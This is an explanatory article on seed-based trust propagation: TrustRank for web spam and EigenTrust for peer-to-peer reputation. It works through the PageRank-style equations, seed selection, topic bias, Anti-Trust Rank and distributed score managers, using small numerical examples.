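# Spreading trust from a few verified seeds in web ranking, reputation systems and networks of AI claims

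## What it means to spread trust from a few verified seeds

Seed-based trust propagation is a method for estimating which items in a large network are reliable when people can check only a few of them by hand. A person examines a small number of web pages, user accounts or claims and picks out the good ones, which become the seeds. An algorithm then passes trust from the seeds along the connections in the network, such as hyperlinks or users' ratings of one another, and gives each item a trust score. The approach began with two systems, EigenTrust (2003), which scores the members of file-sharing networks, and TrustRank (2004), which scores web pages. The computer scientist Hector Garcia-Molina of Stanford University helped develop both.

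TrustRank was designed to combat web spam, pages built to trick search engines into ranking them higher than they deserve. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) gives examples that anyone can recognise without training, such as a page stuffed with thousands of irrelevant keywords in invisible text. Search companies paid specialists to hunt for such pages, but the work was slow. The search engine AltaVista's index held 31 million sites in August 2003, and examining a little over 2,000 of them by hand took weeks. *Know your Neighbors* (Castillo, Donato and colleagues, 2006) describes a later project in which volunteers spent about five minutes on each site. At that rate, one full-time checker would need around 1,300 years to examine every site in the AltaVista index.

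EigenTrust was designed to deal with fake files in peer-to-peer networks, where users' computers, the peers, send files directly to one another with no central check. *Pollution in P2P File Sharing Systems* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2004) measured the problem on KaZaA, then the most popular of these networks, with more than three million active users on a typical day. For many recent hit songs, more than half of the copies in circulation were bad, largely because the music industry was paying companies to plant decoys. A common trick was to put tens of seconds of white noise in the middle of a song, which listeners could notice only after downloading the file. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) had already argued for scoring peers rather than individual files, because a malicious peer can produce unlimited fakes.

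### A walk that starts again at the seeds

Both systems treat the network as a directed graph, which is a set of nodes joined by links that each run one way. On the web, the nodes are pages or whole sites, and the links are hyperlinks. In EigenTrust, the nodes are peers, and a link runs from one peer to another when the first has downloaded from the second and received more good files than bad. The link's weight is the second peer's share of all the first peer's good experience.

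The mathematics comes from PageRank, the link-based ranking method on which Google built its search engine. Page, Brin and colleagues (1998), in *The PageRank Citation Ranking*, compare it to a web surfer who wanders at random. At each step the surfer usually follows one of the links on the current page, choosing among them with equal probability. Now and then the surfer gives up and jumps to a page picked at random from the entire web. A page's PageRank is the fraction of time the surfer spends there in the long run:

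$$r(p) = \alpha \sum_{q \to p} \frac{r(q)}{\omega(q)} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{N}$$

Here r(p) is the score of page p, the sum runs over every page q that links to p, ω(q) is the number of links on page q, and N is the number of pages in the web. Each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to, and p collects the pieces. The damping factor α is the probability that the surfer follows a link on any given step. It is usually 0.85, so the surfer follows between five and six links, on average, before jumping. (Notation varies. The textbook chapter behind the Stanford NLP Group's *PageRank* uses α for the probability of jumping, so its typical value of 0.1 corresponds to 0.9 here.)

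Spammers can exploit the second term because it gives every page (1−α)/N merely for existing, and pages cost almost nothing to create. Ten thousand junk pages each collect this amount and can pass most of the total to a single target. False accounts, pages or agents that one attacker runs in large numbers are called Sybil identities, a term from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002). *The Sybil Attack* proves that, under realistic conditions, a system with no central authority to certify identities cannot keep them out. Castillo and colleagues cite a PageRank ranking of 100 million real web pages in which 11 of the top 20 were pornographic pages that had climbed there through link manipulation.

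Seed-based methods change that second term and leave the rest alone. When the surfer jumps, the destination is always a seed. Written for all pages at once, the equation becomes

$$r = \alpha\, T r + (1-\alpha)\, d$$

where T is the table of links (its entry for p and q is 1/ω(q) if q links to p, and zero otherwise) and d says where the jumps land. With ten seeds, d holds 1/10 for each seed and zero for every other page. In ordinary PageRank it holds 1/N for everybody.

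EigenTrust uses the same equation, but Kamvar and colleagues write *a* for the probability of jumping, which is 1−α here, and call the seeds pre-trusted peers. They suggest choosing the network's designers and first users, who have little motive to wreck what they built. Both groups cite earlier work that favoured chosen nodes. Gyöngyi and colleagues credit the PageRank paper with the idea of biasing the jumps against spam, and Kamvar and colleagues point to Advogato, whose trust metric worked outward from a "seed" of trusted accounts.

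In a web of four pages, good pages A and B link to each other, spam pages C and D link to each other, and no link joins the two pairs. Ordinary PageRank gives each page 0.25. If someone has checked A and the surfer restarts only there, with α at 0.85, A scores 0.54, B scores 0.46, and C and D score exactly zero because no path leads to them from the seed. The spammer could add a million more pages around C and D, and they would all still score zero.

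The idea is still in use. The U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), an exhibit from the Google antitrust case, describes PageRank as "a single signal relating to distance from a known good source". This description is seed-based, but the exhibit gives no formula, and the signal is one of several inputs. PPC Land's *Google court ruling reveals quality signals derived from webpage content*, a news report on the judge's opinion in the case, also describes the signal as a modest part of Google's quality score. *TrustFlow* (March 2026), a paper on reputation among AI agents, starts from the same equation.

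### Good neighbours and honest judges

A walk from the seeds reaches whatever the seeds connect to. Whether those items are good depends on why people make links, and the two systems rest on different assumptions about that.

TrustRank relies on the assumption that good pages seldom link to bad ones, which Gyöngyi and colleagues call approximate isolation. They reason that spam exists to fool search engines and offers readers nothing, so the author of a good page has little reason to link to it. Spam pages often link to good pages, but this doesn't harm the method because trust flows from the linking page to the page it links to.

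Castillo and colleagues provide independent evidence for this. In a May 2006 crawl of the .uk domain, covering about 11,400 hosts, they found that linked hosts tend to be either both spam or both legitimate. Human volunteers supplied many of the labels, and spam was common enough (22% of the hosts that received a label) to make the pattern informative. However, about 3,100 hosts counted as normal purely because of their domain, such as .ac.uk or .police.uk, and public bodies may well link to one another more than ordinary sites do, which could exaggerate the pattern.

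An unmoderated message board is a common exception. Somebody posts a message containing a spam address, and a good page now links to a bad one. Such a link, from an honest item to one that an attacker controls, is called an attack edge. Suppose we add a link from B to C in the four-page web. Half of what B passes on now goes to C, and it circulates between C and D until the next restart. The scores become 0.23 for A, 0.20 for B, 0.31 for C and 0.26 for D, so a single bad link has put a spam page above the seed. The example exaggerates the effect on the real web, where a page with a hundred links would pass only a hundredth of its trust along the bad one. But C and D scored zero in the first version only because the link from B was missing.

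EigenTrust relies on transitive trust. In its simplest form, if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A has some reason to trust C. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) gives the standard formula:

$$T_{A,C} = T_{A,B} \times T_{B,C}$$

If A trusts B at 0.8 and B trusts C at 0.5, multiplying the two means A should trust C at 0.4. This makes sense only if the 0.8 measures how far A can rely on B's opinions of other peers, but A only has a record of the files B has supplied. Kamvar and colleagues therefore assume that a peer that supplies genuine files will probably also rate other peers truthfully.

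Many good suppliers are not reliable recommenders. A plumber who does excellent work may still recommend a terrible electrician because they are cousins. Kamvar and colleagues simulate a deliberate version of this with peers they call malicious spies. A spy uploads only authentic files, earns good ratings for them, and then gives all its trust to accomplices who upload only fakes.

The two assumptions sound alike, but their failures need different fixes. On the message board, an honest site ended up with a link its owner would never have chosen, which moderation would fix. Everyone who rated the spy highly did so accurately, because the spy's files were good, so rating files more carefully would not help. Someone would have to check the spy's ratings of others. *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (2026) identifies this as a gap in existing trust models, which pass trust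 forward but have no way to hold an endorser accountable when the endorsed party turns out badly. The paper proposes sending penalties back up the chain of endorsements.

The honey pot fits under both. A spammer puts up something useful, such as a copy of the documentation for the Unix operating system, and hides links to spam in it. Honest people link to the documentation, and the hidden links pass their trust on to the spam. A checker who looks only at the content would call the honey pot a good page that vouches for bad ones, like the spy. A checker who considers the owner's intent would call it spam that has tricked honest people into linking to it, which means approximate isolation has failed. For TrustRank, the checker examined both a site and the sites it linked to, looking for an intention to deceive, and so would have counted a honey pot caught this way as spam.

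### What a trust score can promise

Gyöngyi and colleagues use the example of 100 pages, each with a trust score of 0.7, to explain why it is too much to expect the score to mean that each page has a 70% chance of being good. They write T(p) for the trust score of page p and O(p) for the result of a human check, or "oracle call", which is 1 if the person finds the page good and 0 if not. They then describe three properties that a trust score might have.

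In the most ambitious interpretation, a page's trust score is the probability that the page is good, T(p) = Pr[O(p) = 1], where O(p) is 1 if a person checking page p would judge it good and 0 if bad. If 100 pages each scored 0.7 and a person checked them all, about 70 would turn out good and 30 bad.

A weaker requirement is correct ordering, meaning that page p scores lower than page q exactly when p is less likely to be good. This is enough for sorting search results. If another hundred pages score 0.4, a smaller proportion of them should be good, but the scores do not show how much smaller. The real proportions could be 95% and 90%.

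The remaining option is a safe threshold, a cut-off δ above which every page is good. If δ is 0.6, all 100 pages must be good, whereas under the probability reading we would expect 30 to be bad. Gyöngyi and colleagues write the threshold condition as T(p) > δ ⇔ O(p) = 1. Taken literally, the double arrow also means that every page at or below the cut-off is bad. In words, they make the weaker and more sensible claim that you can't tell from a score below the cut-off whether a page is good.

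TrustRank aims to order pages by how likely they are to be good and to set a threshold for trusting them. "Combating Web Spam with TrustRank" describes a score that gives the true probability that a page is good as very hard to achieve. TrustRank's scores can't be such probabilities, because they add up to at most 1 across all sites. With 31 million sites, the average is at most about three in a hundred million. Even in the paper's seven-page example, the highest score is 0.18, for a page that the human check had already found good.

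EigenTrust's scores are also relative. Kamvar and colleagues write that the input ratings have "no absolute interpretation", so if a peer gives two others the same rating, both may be excellent or both may be mediocre. This matters little in a file-sharing network, where the system only has to choose among the several peers that answer a request. It chooses at random, with probabilities proportional to the scores.

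A score of zero needs the most care to interpret, because it can mean either that an item is bad or that no trust has reached it. More than 13 million of the 31 million AltaVista sites had no incoming links, so TrustRank gave them zero regardless of their quality. In EigenTrust, every new peer starts at zero, the same score as peers that have uploaded only fakes. Kamvar and colleagues therefore set a 10% chance of downloading from a peer with zero trust, because new peers might otherwise never be able to earn any.

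## Choosing which items to verify by hand

An item that no path reaches from a seed scores zero, so the choice of seeds limits what the method can find. Gyöngyi and colleagues assume that a person can check only L pages, and they aim to pick the L pages that will reveal the most about the others. In their study, people made 1,250 checks to find seeds and another 1,000 to test the result. Picking pages at random would waste many of those checks, because a random page may link to almost nothing, and a good page without links passes on no trust.

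### Pages that lead to many others

An obvious improvement is to prefer pages with many outgoing links. But a page can link to a hundred dead ends, so Gyöngyi and colleagues look further ahead, for pages that link to many pages that link to many pages in turn. PageRank does the same thing in the opposite direction, with incoming links. They therefore reverse every link in the web and run PageRank on the result, which they call inverse PageRank:

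$$s(p) = \alpha \sum_{p \to q} \frac{s(q)}{\iota(q)} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{N}$$

Here s(p) measures how desirable page p is as a seed, the sum runs over every page q that p links to, and ι(q) is the number of pages that link to q. Page p gets credit for each page it links to, and more credit if few other pages link to it.

The formula scores each page separately, so it can pick seeds that lead to the same pages. Suppose pages 1 and 2 both link to pages 4, 5 and 6, while page 3 links only to page 7. Pages 1 and 2 score 0.05 each and page 3 scores 0.04, so someone who can check only two pages would choose pages 1 and 2 and reach only pages 4, 5 and 6. Replacing either one with page 3 would also reach page 7.

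Finding the best set exactly would require comparing whole sets of seeds, and there are more than 10⁶⁸ ways to choose just ten from 31 million sites. Gyöngyi and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a practical amount of time. A standard shortcut is to keep adding whichever page reaches the most new pages. This always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage, but it requires first working out what each of the 31 million sites can reach. Inverse PageRank, by contrast, takes about as much computing as PageRank.

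If a page's trust splits equally among its links, a seed with more links also passes less trust to each page. A seed at page 2 gives pages 4, 5 and 6 a third of a point each, while a seed at page 3 gives page 7 a whole point. Checking page 3 therefore yields stronger evidence about fewer pages, which may be better for someone who needs to be sure.

People mostly look at the first few search results, so a mistake about a highly ranked page does more harm than a mistake about one that nobody sees. This favors checking pages with high PageRank, which also tend to link to other pages with high PageRank. Gyöngyi and colleagues compared high PageRank with inverse PageRank on artificial web graphs and found inverse PageRank slightly better at identifying useful seeds. They chose inverse PageRank for the real web based on this weak evidence.

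### From 31 million sites to 178

They ranked all 31 million AltaVista sites by inverse PageRank and kept the top 25,000. The very top of this list was full of spam. Many of the sites were copies of the Open Directory, a large human-edited catalogue of the web. Some spammers had copied all of it, either to use it as a honey pot or because some ranking methods reward pages that link to many good sites.

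Inverse PageRank rates a copy of a directory very highly because the copy has all the original's links to an enormous number of sites. This weakness is inherent in the method, since a page's inverse PageRank depends on its own outgoing links, which its owner can add at will. To raise a page's ordinary PageRank, a spammer has to obtain links from other people.

Checking all 25,000 sites would have taken one person about a year at five minutes a site, the pace of the volunteers in the .uk project. Gyöngyi and colleagues instead removed every site that none of the major web directories listed. This cut the list to about 7,900, and when they sampled the discarded sites they found hardly any reputable ones. In effect, they reused the work of the directories' editors, who had already picked out useful sites and were unlikely to have listed a stolen copy of their own directory.

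They then examined the top 1,250 of the remaining sites by hand and accepted 178, about one in seven. They accepted so few because a seed had to be free of spam and also have a clearly identifiable authority in control of its contents, such as a government body, a university or a company. They required an authority because a site with a real institution behind it is less likely to deteriorate soon after somebody checks it. The 1,072 rejected sites therefore include an unknown number of good ones that had no such institution.

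Gyöngyi and colleagues chose all their candidates before checking any. For future work, they suggest a more efficient procedure that uses the results of the first checks to help decide what to check next. A checker who finds that the first twenty candidates are all copies of one directory could skip the remaining copies.

### Seeds among anonymous peers

EigenTrust's designers could not inspect candidates in this way because they wanted peers to remain anonymous behind usernames. They suggested using the network's designers and first users, which relies on personal acquaintance instead. Kamvar and colleagues add that there should be very few pre-trusted peers and that none may belong to a malicious collective, a group of peers who rate one another highly to gain trust. Their simulations used three pre-trusted peers. If one had belonged to such a group, a third of all restarts would have landed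 inside it.

Only the pre-trusted peers need to know they have this role, so attackers can't simply look up which peers to win over. High scores might still reveal who they are, but in the simulations their scores were above average and rarely the highest.

Kamvar and colleagues say the choice of pre-trusted peers is important but leave methods for choosing them outside the scope of their paper. Their simulations don't show how to choose them either. The three seeds served a network with 60 other good peers and 42 malicious ones, were always online, and started with ten neighbours each, while ordinary good peers started with two. In the same proportion, the AltaVista index would have needed nearly 900,000 seeds. Nine years later, in *Flow-based reputation*, Simone, Škorić and Zannone (2012) wrote that nobody had yet studied in enough detail how the starting reputations and the damping factor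 affect the scores in such systems.

### Communities far from any seed

Even a set of flawless seeds can be unfair to good items. If most of the seeds are about sport, a good page about image processing may be many links away from any of them and score lower than a spam page that has fooled one sports site. Wu, Goel and Davison, in *Topical TrustRank*, show where this coverage bias comes from. Suppose we divide m seeds into topics, with m₁ seeds in the first topic, m₂ in the second and so on, and run TrustRank separately from each topic's seeds to get scores t₁, t₂ and so on. The ordinary TrustRank score t is then a weighted average:

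$$t = \sum_i \frac{m_i}{m}\, t_i$$

If 9,000 seeds are about sport and 1,000 are about image processing, the sport scores count nine times as much. These weights reflect only the number of seeds on each topic, not a judgment that sport is nine times as trustworthy.

Topical TrustRank drops the weights and adds up the separate topic scores, so every topic contributes the same total trust. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a network of eight pages, where one topic has a single seed and another has two. Page 3 is one link from the single seed, and page 6 is two links from the nearest seed. TrustRank gives page 6 the higher score, 0.085 against 0.060, because page 6 receives trust from the topic with two seeds. Weighting the topics equally reverses the order, with 0.173 for page 3 and 0.152 for page 6.

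Wu and colleagues ran their main experiment on a crawl of about 350,000 Swiss sites. For seeds they used all 20,005 sites in a web directory with 20 topics. The search company that supplied the crawl also gave them a list of 3,589 known spam sites. They sorted the sites by PageRank and cut the list into 20 buckets, each holding 5% of the total PageRank, so the top buckets held a few prominent sites. They then filled buckets of the same sizes using each of the other rankings, counted the spam sites in the top ten buckets, and added up how many buckets the spam sites had dropped from their PageRank positions.

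| Ranking | Spam sites in top ten buckets | Total buckets fallen |
|---|---|---|
| PageRank | 90 | – |
| TrustRank | 58 | 4,537 |
| Random groups of seeds (average of ten trials) | 54.9 | 4,551 |
| Topical TrustRank | 42 | 4,620 |
| Topical TrustRank with refinements | 33 | 4,617 |

Splitting the seeds into unequal groups changes their weights even if the groups are arbitrary, so the improvement might have had nothing to do with topics. As a control, Wu and colleagues divided the same seeds at random into groups of the same sizes as the topics. Ten such divisions left between 46 and 74 spam sites in the top ten buckets. All ten did worse than the division by topic, and three did worse than ordinary TrustRank.

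The refinements included splitting the 20 topics into 326 narrower ones, discarding the lower-scoring half of each topic's seeds, and giving more weight to seeds with high PageRank. Together they left 43% fewer spam sites in the top buckets than TrustRank did. This figure probably overstates the improvement, because Wu and colleagues tried out the refinements on the same labelled sites they used to measure it. The benefit was also confined to the top of the ranking. The 3,589 spam sites fell by an average of about 1.3 buckets with either TrustRank or Topical TrustRank.

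A second experiment, on 65 million pages from January 2001, had no ready-made list of spam. Wu and colleagues took 194,000 seed pages from the Open Directory, under 17 topics, and examined samples of the pages that each method had placed in a lower bucket than PageRank had. Spam made up 30 of 148 pages for TrustRank (20%) and 50 of 164 for Topical TrustRank (30%), so most of the sampled pages were not spam under either method. If the two methods were equally good, samples of this size would show a gap that wide about one time in 25.

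About 80% of the pages in that crawl had a score of zero, because no path led to them from any of the 194,000 seeds. Topical TrustRank can't raise these pages' scores, because it adds up 17 topic scores that are all zero. It helps communities with too few seeds, but a community that no seed reaches needs a seed of its own.

Treating topics equally also has a drawback, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge. If a topic with ten seeds receives as much trust as one with thousands, each of the ten seeds passes on a large amount, and spam pages in small communities rise in the ranking along with the good ones.

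### A few strict seeds or thousands of loose ones

The TrustRank seed set has 178 members and the Swiss set has 20,005. In *Larger is Better*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2008) argue for a large set. Each seed receives (1−α)/n directly from the restarts, where n is the number of seeds, and when n is small this alone is enough to put the seeds at the top of the ranking. In their crawl of 358,245 mostly Chinese sites, 100 random seeds took an average of 95.5 of the top 100 places, so someone using that ranking would mainly learn which sites had been seeds. With 3,200 seeds, the number fell to 15.

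Jiang and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, using enough seeds that each seed's direct share is smaller than the score of the site in 1,000th place. This should keep the top 100 results reasonably free of this effect. That site's score was about 0.00004, so with α at 0.85 the rule gives 0.15/0.00004, or 3,750 seeds. In their trials, the proportion of seeds that reached the top 100 levelled off at about 4,000 seeds.

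They also compared a small hand-picked set with a large automatic one containing every site in the .gov and .edu domains. Good sites kept roughly the same positions with either set, while spam sites fell further with the large one. This advantage may have come partly from the kind of seeds as well as their number, because every seed in the large set had an institution behind it, which Gyöngyi and colleagues had required for other reasons.

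A large set of seeds also limits the damage from a mistake. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues make this argument in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, which describes a system for detecting fake accounts on social networks. If a fake account is mistakenly chosen as one of many seeds, it receives only a small fraction of the trust. Having many seeds also lets the operator place some in each of the separate communities that social networks tend to contain. And because any genuine user can serve as a seed, attackers have more trouble working out whom to befriend.

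A small seed set has the advantage that people can check it properly. Among the 20,005 Swiss seeds, Wu and colleagues found 95 sites that were on the search company's own spam list. Directory editors may not be good at spotting spam, and they may knowingly list a spam site because its content is useful. Wu and colleagues could not check every seed by hand, so they tried cleaning the set automatically. Keeping only seeds with high PageRank raised the number of spam sites in the top buckets from 42 to 54. Keeping the half of each topic's seeds with the highest trust scores left the number at 42 and moved spam slightly further down the rankings overall.

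In ordinary TrustRank, those 95 bad seeds would together receive only 0.47% of the restarts. A single bad site among the 178 strict seeds would receive 0.56% by itself and would rank near the very top. A small seed set therefore has to be almost perfect, while a large one can be chosen fairly carelessly as long as its errors are scattered. If one attacker controls many of the bad seeds, their shares add up.

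Even a seed set that starts with no spam can go bad, because a seed's domain can expire and, as Wu and colleagues point out, a spammer can buy it along with the trust the previous owner earned. Some of the 95 may have been honest when they were listed and gone bad this way later, but a single crawl can't show how many, or how quickly it happens. Jiang and colleagues consider hand-picked sets awkward to refresh for this reason, whereas anyone can rerun a rule such as "every .edu site" on each new crawl. The rule picks up new sites automatically, but someone would still have to check the old ones for break-ins by spammers. At five minutes a site, rechecking 178 seeds takes about two working days, and rechecking 20,005 takes about ten months.

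## Computing trust scores from the seeds

TrustRank and EigenTrust both compute scores in rounds. In each round, every item passes most of its trust along its links, and the seeds receive new trust from the restarts. The rounds continue until the scores barely change. The two systems build their links from different evidence and handle dead ends and bad behaviour differently.

### TrustRank on a web of seven pages

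Once a person has checked the candidates with the highest inverse PageRank, the good ones become the seeds. The scores t start out equal to the seed list d, which gives every seed an equal share, and each round replaces them with

$$t \leftarrow \alpha\, T t + (1-\alpha)\, d$$

Gyöngyi and colleagues run 20 rounds with α at 0.85. They demonstrate the method on a small web:

| Page | Good or bad | Links to | Trust score |
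|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | 2 | 0 |
| 2 (seed) | good | 3, 4 | 0.18 |
| 3 | good | 2 | 0.12 |
| 4 (seed) | good | 5 | 0.15 |
| 5 | bad | 6, 7 | 0.13 |
| 6 | bad | 3 | 0.05 |
| 7 | bad | none | 0.05 |

Someone who can check only three of these pages would check 2, 4 and 5, which have the highest inverse PageRank. Page 5 turns out to be bad, so pages 2 and 4 become the seeds and start with 0.5 each. In the first round, page 2 sends 0.21 to each of pages 3 and 4 (0.85 × 0.5, split two ways). Page 4 has only one link, so it sends 0.43 to page 5. The restarts give pages 2 and 4 another 0.075 each. At this point a spam page has the highest score of all. The scores swing about for several more rounds and then settle at the values that satisfy these equations:

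$$\begin{aligned}
t_1 &= 0\\
t_2 &= 0.85\,(t_1 + t_3) + 0.075\\
t_3 &= 0.85\,(t_2/2 + t_6)\\
t_4 &= 0.85\,t_2/2 + 0.075\\
t_5 &= 0.85\,t_4\\
t_6 = t_7 &= 0.85\,t_5/2
\end{aligned}$$

Page 3, for instance, receives 0.076 from page 2 and 0.046 from page 6, which makes 0.12.

The result is mostly sensible, with pages 2, 3 and 4 well above pages 6 and 7, but it contains two mistakes. Bad page 5 outranks good page 3, because page 4 links only to page 5, while page 2 divides its trust between two pages. Good page 1 gets a score of zero, because no page links to it.

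Checking one more page would have helped with both. Page 1 is next on the inverse PageRank list, and as a third seed it would score 0.05. Page 3 would then outrank page 5, by 0.13 to 0.11, because page 1 passes trust to page 2, which passes some of it to page 3. Page 5 would still rank above page 1, even though somebody had checked page 1 and found it good.

Pages 2 and 4, the two seeds, passed the same human check, but page 2 scores higher. Gyöngyi and colleagues see this as an improvement on the original verdicts, because page 3's high score makes its link to page 2 further evidence that page 2 is good. That evidence is weak here, since all of page 3's trust comes from page 2 itself and from page 6, which is spam.

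The scores add up to only 0.69. Page 7 has no outgoing links, so the trust it would have passed on disappears each round.

### EigenTrust with four peers

Web pages already link to each other, but EigenTrust has to build links between peers from their records of downloads. Suppose four people share files. Ann is the only pre-trusted peer, and Dave mostly uploads fakes.

| | from Ann | from Ben | from Cara | from Dave |
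|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's downloads | – | 8 good, 2 bad | 3 good, 1 bad | 1 good, 5 bad |
| Ben's downloads | 5 good, 1 bad | – | 4 good | none |
| Cara's downloads | none | none | – | none |
| Dave's downloads | none | none | none | – |

Each peer starts by subtracting bad downloads from good ones. Kamvar and colleagues write the result as s_ij, where i is the peer giving the rating and j is the peer receiving it. Ann's ratings are 6 for Ben, 2 for Cara and −4 for Dave. EigenTrust then replaces negative ratings with zero and divides each peer's ratings by their total:

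$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max(s_{ij},0)}{\sum_j \max(s_{ij},0)}$$

Ann therefore gives 0.75 of her trust to Ben, 0.25 to Cara and nothing to Dave. Ben gives half to Ann and half to Cara. Cara and Dave have not downloaded anything, so the formula would divide by zero. EigenTrust instead gives all their trust to the pre-trusted peers, which here means Ann.

The scores come from repeating

$$t \leftarrow (1-a)\,C^{\mathsf T} t + a\,p$$

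where C is the table of the c_ij values and p is the seed list, with a 1 for Ann and zeros for everyone else. The superscript T turns the table on its side, so that each peer collects the trust that others give it. With *a* at 0.15, which corresponds to α at 0.85, the scores settle at 0.47 for Ann, 0.30 for Ben, 0.23 for Cara and zero for Dave.

The calculation uses the seed list p in three ways. It takes its starting scores from p, which generally makes it settle faster when some peers are malicious. It uses p in place of the missing opinions of peers like Cara. And in every round, it sends some trust back to the pre-trusted peers in p. Without these restarts, a malicious group whose members rate only one another would keep any trust that reached it. The restarts also guarantee that the scores settle, which took fewer than ten rounds in a simulated network of 1,000 peers.

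TrustRank could use the second of these to deal with its dead end. If page 7 sent its trust back to the seeds, pages 2 and 4, the seven scores would add up to 1. But the ranking would stay the same, because the seeds would receive the returned trust in the usual proportions and every score would rise by 45%.

### What the division throws away

The division prevents Dave from outweighing everyone else's ratings by claiming a million good downloads from a friend. He can only decide how to share out his own score, which is currently zero.

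But the division also discards useful information, as Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge. Ann and Ben both give Dave a zero, although Ann has received five fakes from him and Ben has never dealt with him.

It also ignores how much evidence supports a rating. Suppose Cara now downloads one file from Dave, and it is good. Dave is the only person she has rated, so he gets all her trust. His score jumps from zero to 0.16, close to Cara's own new score of 0.19. Ann's six downloads from him make no difference, because EigenTrust changed her rating of −4 to zero. A system that added up the ratings, as eBay did, would have put Dave at −3.

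As a partial remedy, Kamvar and colleagues suggest that each peer average the global scores with its own ratings when choosing where to download. If Ann weights the two equally, Dave's score falls to 0.08 for her, and Ben's is 0.50. This protects Ann from a peer who has already cheated her, but it doesn't help Ben, who has no experience with Dave and has to rely on the global score.

EigenTrust's scores also affect the evidence used for the next scores, because peers with high scores get more chances to upload. Kamvar and colleagues tested this in simulations with 20 good peers and no malicious ones. When everyone downloaded from the highest-scoring peer available, a single peer handled nearly every request it could answer. A different peer dominated in each run, so early luck largely determined which one it was. EigenTrust's weighted random choice kept the load close to what it would have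 been without scores. One peer that had dominated under the first rule now handled about 8% of requests.

### Score managers

A search engine can compute TrustRank on its own machines. A file-sharing network has no central computer, so the peers have to do the work themselves. The calculation divides up easily, because a peer's new score depends only on the scores and ratings of those who have downloaded from it:

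$$t_i \leftarrow (1-a)\,(c_{1i}t_1 + \dots + c_{ni}t_n) + a\,p_i$$

Most peers deal with few others, so most of these terms are zero and each round requires few messages. But Dave could calculate his own score and falsely announce that it was 0.9.

EigenTrust therefore has other peers, called score managers, calculate each score. A hash function turns any text into an effectively random but repeatable number. Applied to Dave's network address, it gives a point on an imaginary map. Each peer is responsible for one region of the map, and the peer whose region contains Dave's point becomes his score manager. Several hash functions give him several managers. Anyone who wants Dave's score can find the managers from his address, ask all of them, and accept the majority answer. When a manager leaves the network, it hands its records to a neighbour on the map.

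Kamvar and colleagues argue that this makes cheating difficult. Dave cannot arrange to manage his own score because he cannot choose his place on the map. The managers cannot work out whose score they are calculating, so they cannot favour their friends. If a single manager is dishonest, the others outvote it.

The vote works only if most of a peer's managers are honest. With three managers chosen at random, a malicious group that makes up 10% of the network would control the majority for about 3% of peers, and a group of 40% would control it for about 35%. Kamvar and colleagues accept that a group of more than 40% could influence the scores. Their simulations include networks in which 70% of peers are malicious, but the managers in them always calculate scores correctly, so the simulations test only the formula, not the voting system.

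The main differences between the two systems are:

| | TrustRank | EigenTrust |
|---|---|---|
| What a link means | one site has a hyperlink to another | one peer has had more good files than bad from another |
| How trust divides | equally among the links | in proportion to good downloads minus bad |
| Trust at a dead end | disappears | returns to the seeds |
| Who calculates | the search engine | score managers |
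| Evidence that an item is bad | the item cannot be a seed | cancels good ratings, but cannot take a rating below zero |

### Checks that found something bad

In the seven-page example, TrustRank ranked page 5 above page 3 even though a person had checked page 5 and found it bad. The algorithm uses a bad verdict only to keep the page out of the seed list. The same happened on a larger scale with AltaVista, where any spam sites among the rejected candidates kept whatever trust reached them through links.

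In the same paper, Gyöngyi and colleagues describe a cruder scheme that does use these verdicts. It gives full trust to every page within a few links of a good seed, but gives zero to any page that a person has found bad and ignores paths through such pages. In the seven-page web, adding this rule to TrustRank would stop page 5 from receiving trust or passing it on, so all three bad pages would score zero. Pages 2 and 4 would score 0.12 each, and page 3 would score 0.05.

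Page 3 would lose more than half its score, though, because some of its trust had been coming from page 6. The rule worked this well only because page 5 was the only route to the other bad pages. Spammers usually have other routes, and people have checked only a few of them.

Pages judged bad can also help identify bad pages that nobody has checked. If good pages seldom link to bad ones, a page that links to a known-bad page is probably bad too. *Web Spam Detection with Anti-Trust Rank* (Krishnan and Raj, 2006) turned this reasoning into an algorithm. It reverses every link, replaces the good seeds with known-bad ones, and runs the same calculation as TrustRank, so a high score means a page is suspicious. An earlier method, BadRank, followed the same reasoning, and some search engines were believed to use it.

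Anti-Trust Rank needs seeds that many pages link to, directly or through other pages, because distrust flows against the direction of the links. Krishnan and Raj therefore choose spam pages with high PageRank. These pages also do the most damage in search results, so having people check them would be useful even if the algorithm failed.

"Web Spam Detection with Anti-Trust Rank" reports a test of the method on a 2002 crawl of 18.5 million pages from the .uk domain. Checking enough pages by hand would have taken too long, so a page counted as spam if its address contained a word such as "viagra" or "casino". This rule labelled 52,285 pages as spam, or 0.28% of the total. The test compared the pages with the highest distrust scores, computed from 40 spam seeds, with the pages with the lowest TrustRank scores, computed from 40 good seeds. Anti-Trust Rank's selections contained a larger share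 of spam at almost every size tested, from ten pages to 100,000. The spam it found also had more than six times the average PageRank of the spam that TrustRank found. Using 80 or 120 seeds improved the results substantially.

This comparison put TrustRank at a disadvantage, because a page with very low trust may just be far from the 40 seeds, and more than 99% of the pages in the crawl were not spam by this measure. The test also favoured Anti-Trust Rank, because Krishnan and Raj used the same list of words to find the spam seeds and to judge the results. Casino sites often link to other casino sites, so a method that starts from casino sites will find many of them. The experiment provides less evidence about spam whose addresses look ordinary.

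Gan and Suel's *Improving Web Spam Classifiers Using Link Structure* provides more direct evidence about the links. They used a program to label 239,272 Swiss hosts as spam or not, based on their text and links, and then looked at each one's neighbours. Among sites with more than five outgoing links, many spam sites linked only to other spam, while almost no legitimate sites did. Gan and Suel point out that these labels contain errors, but they also had a set of sites labelled by hand. On that set, changing a site's label to match the sites it linked to made the program more accurate. Changing it to match the sites that linked to it helped only when they gave less weight to links from sites with many outgoing links.

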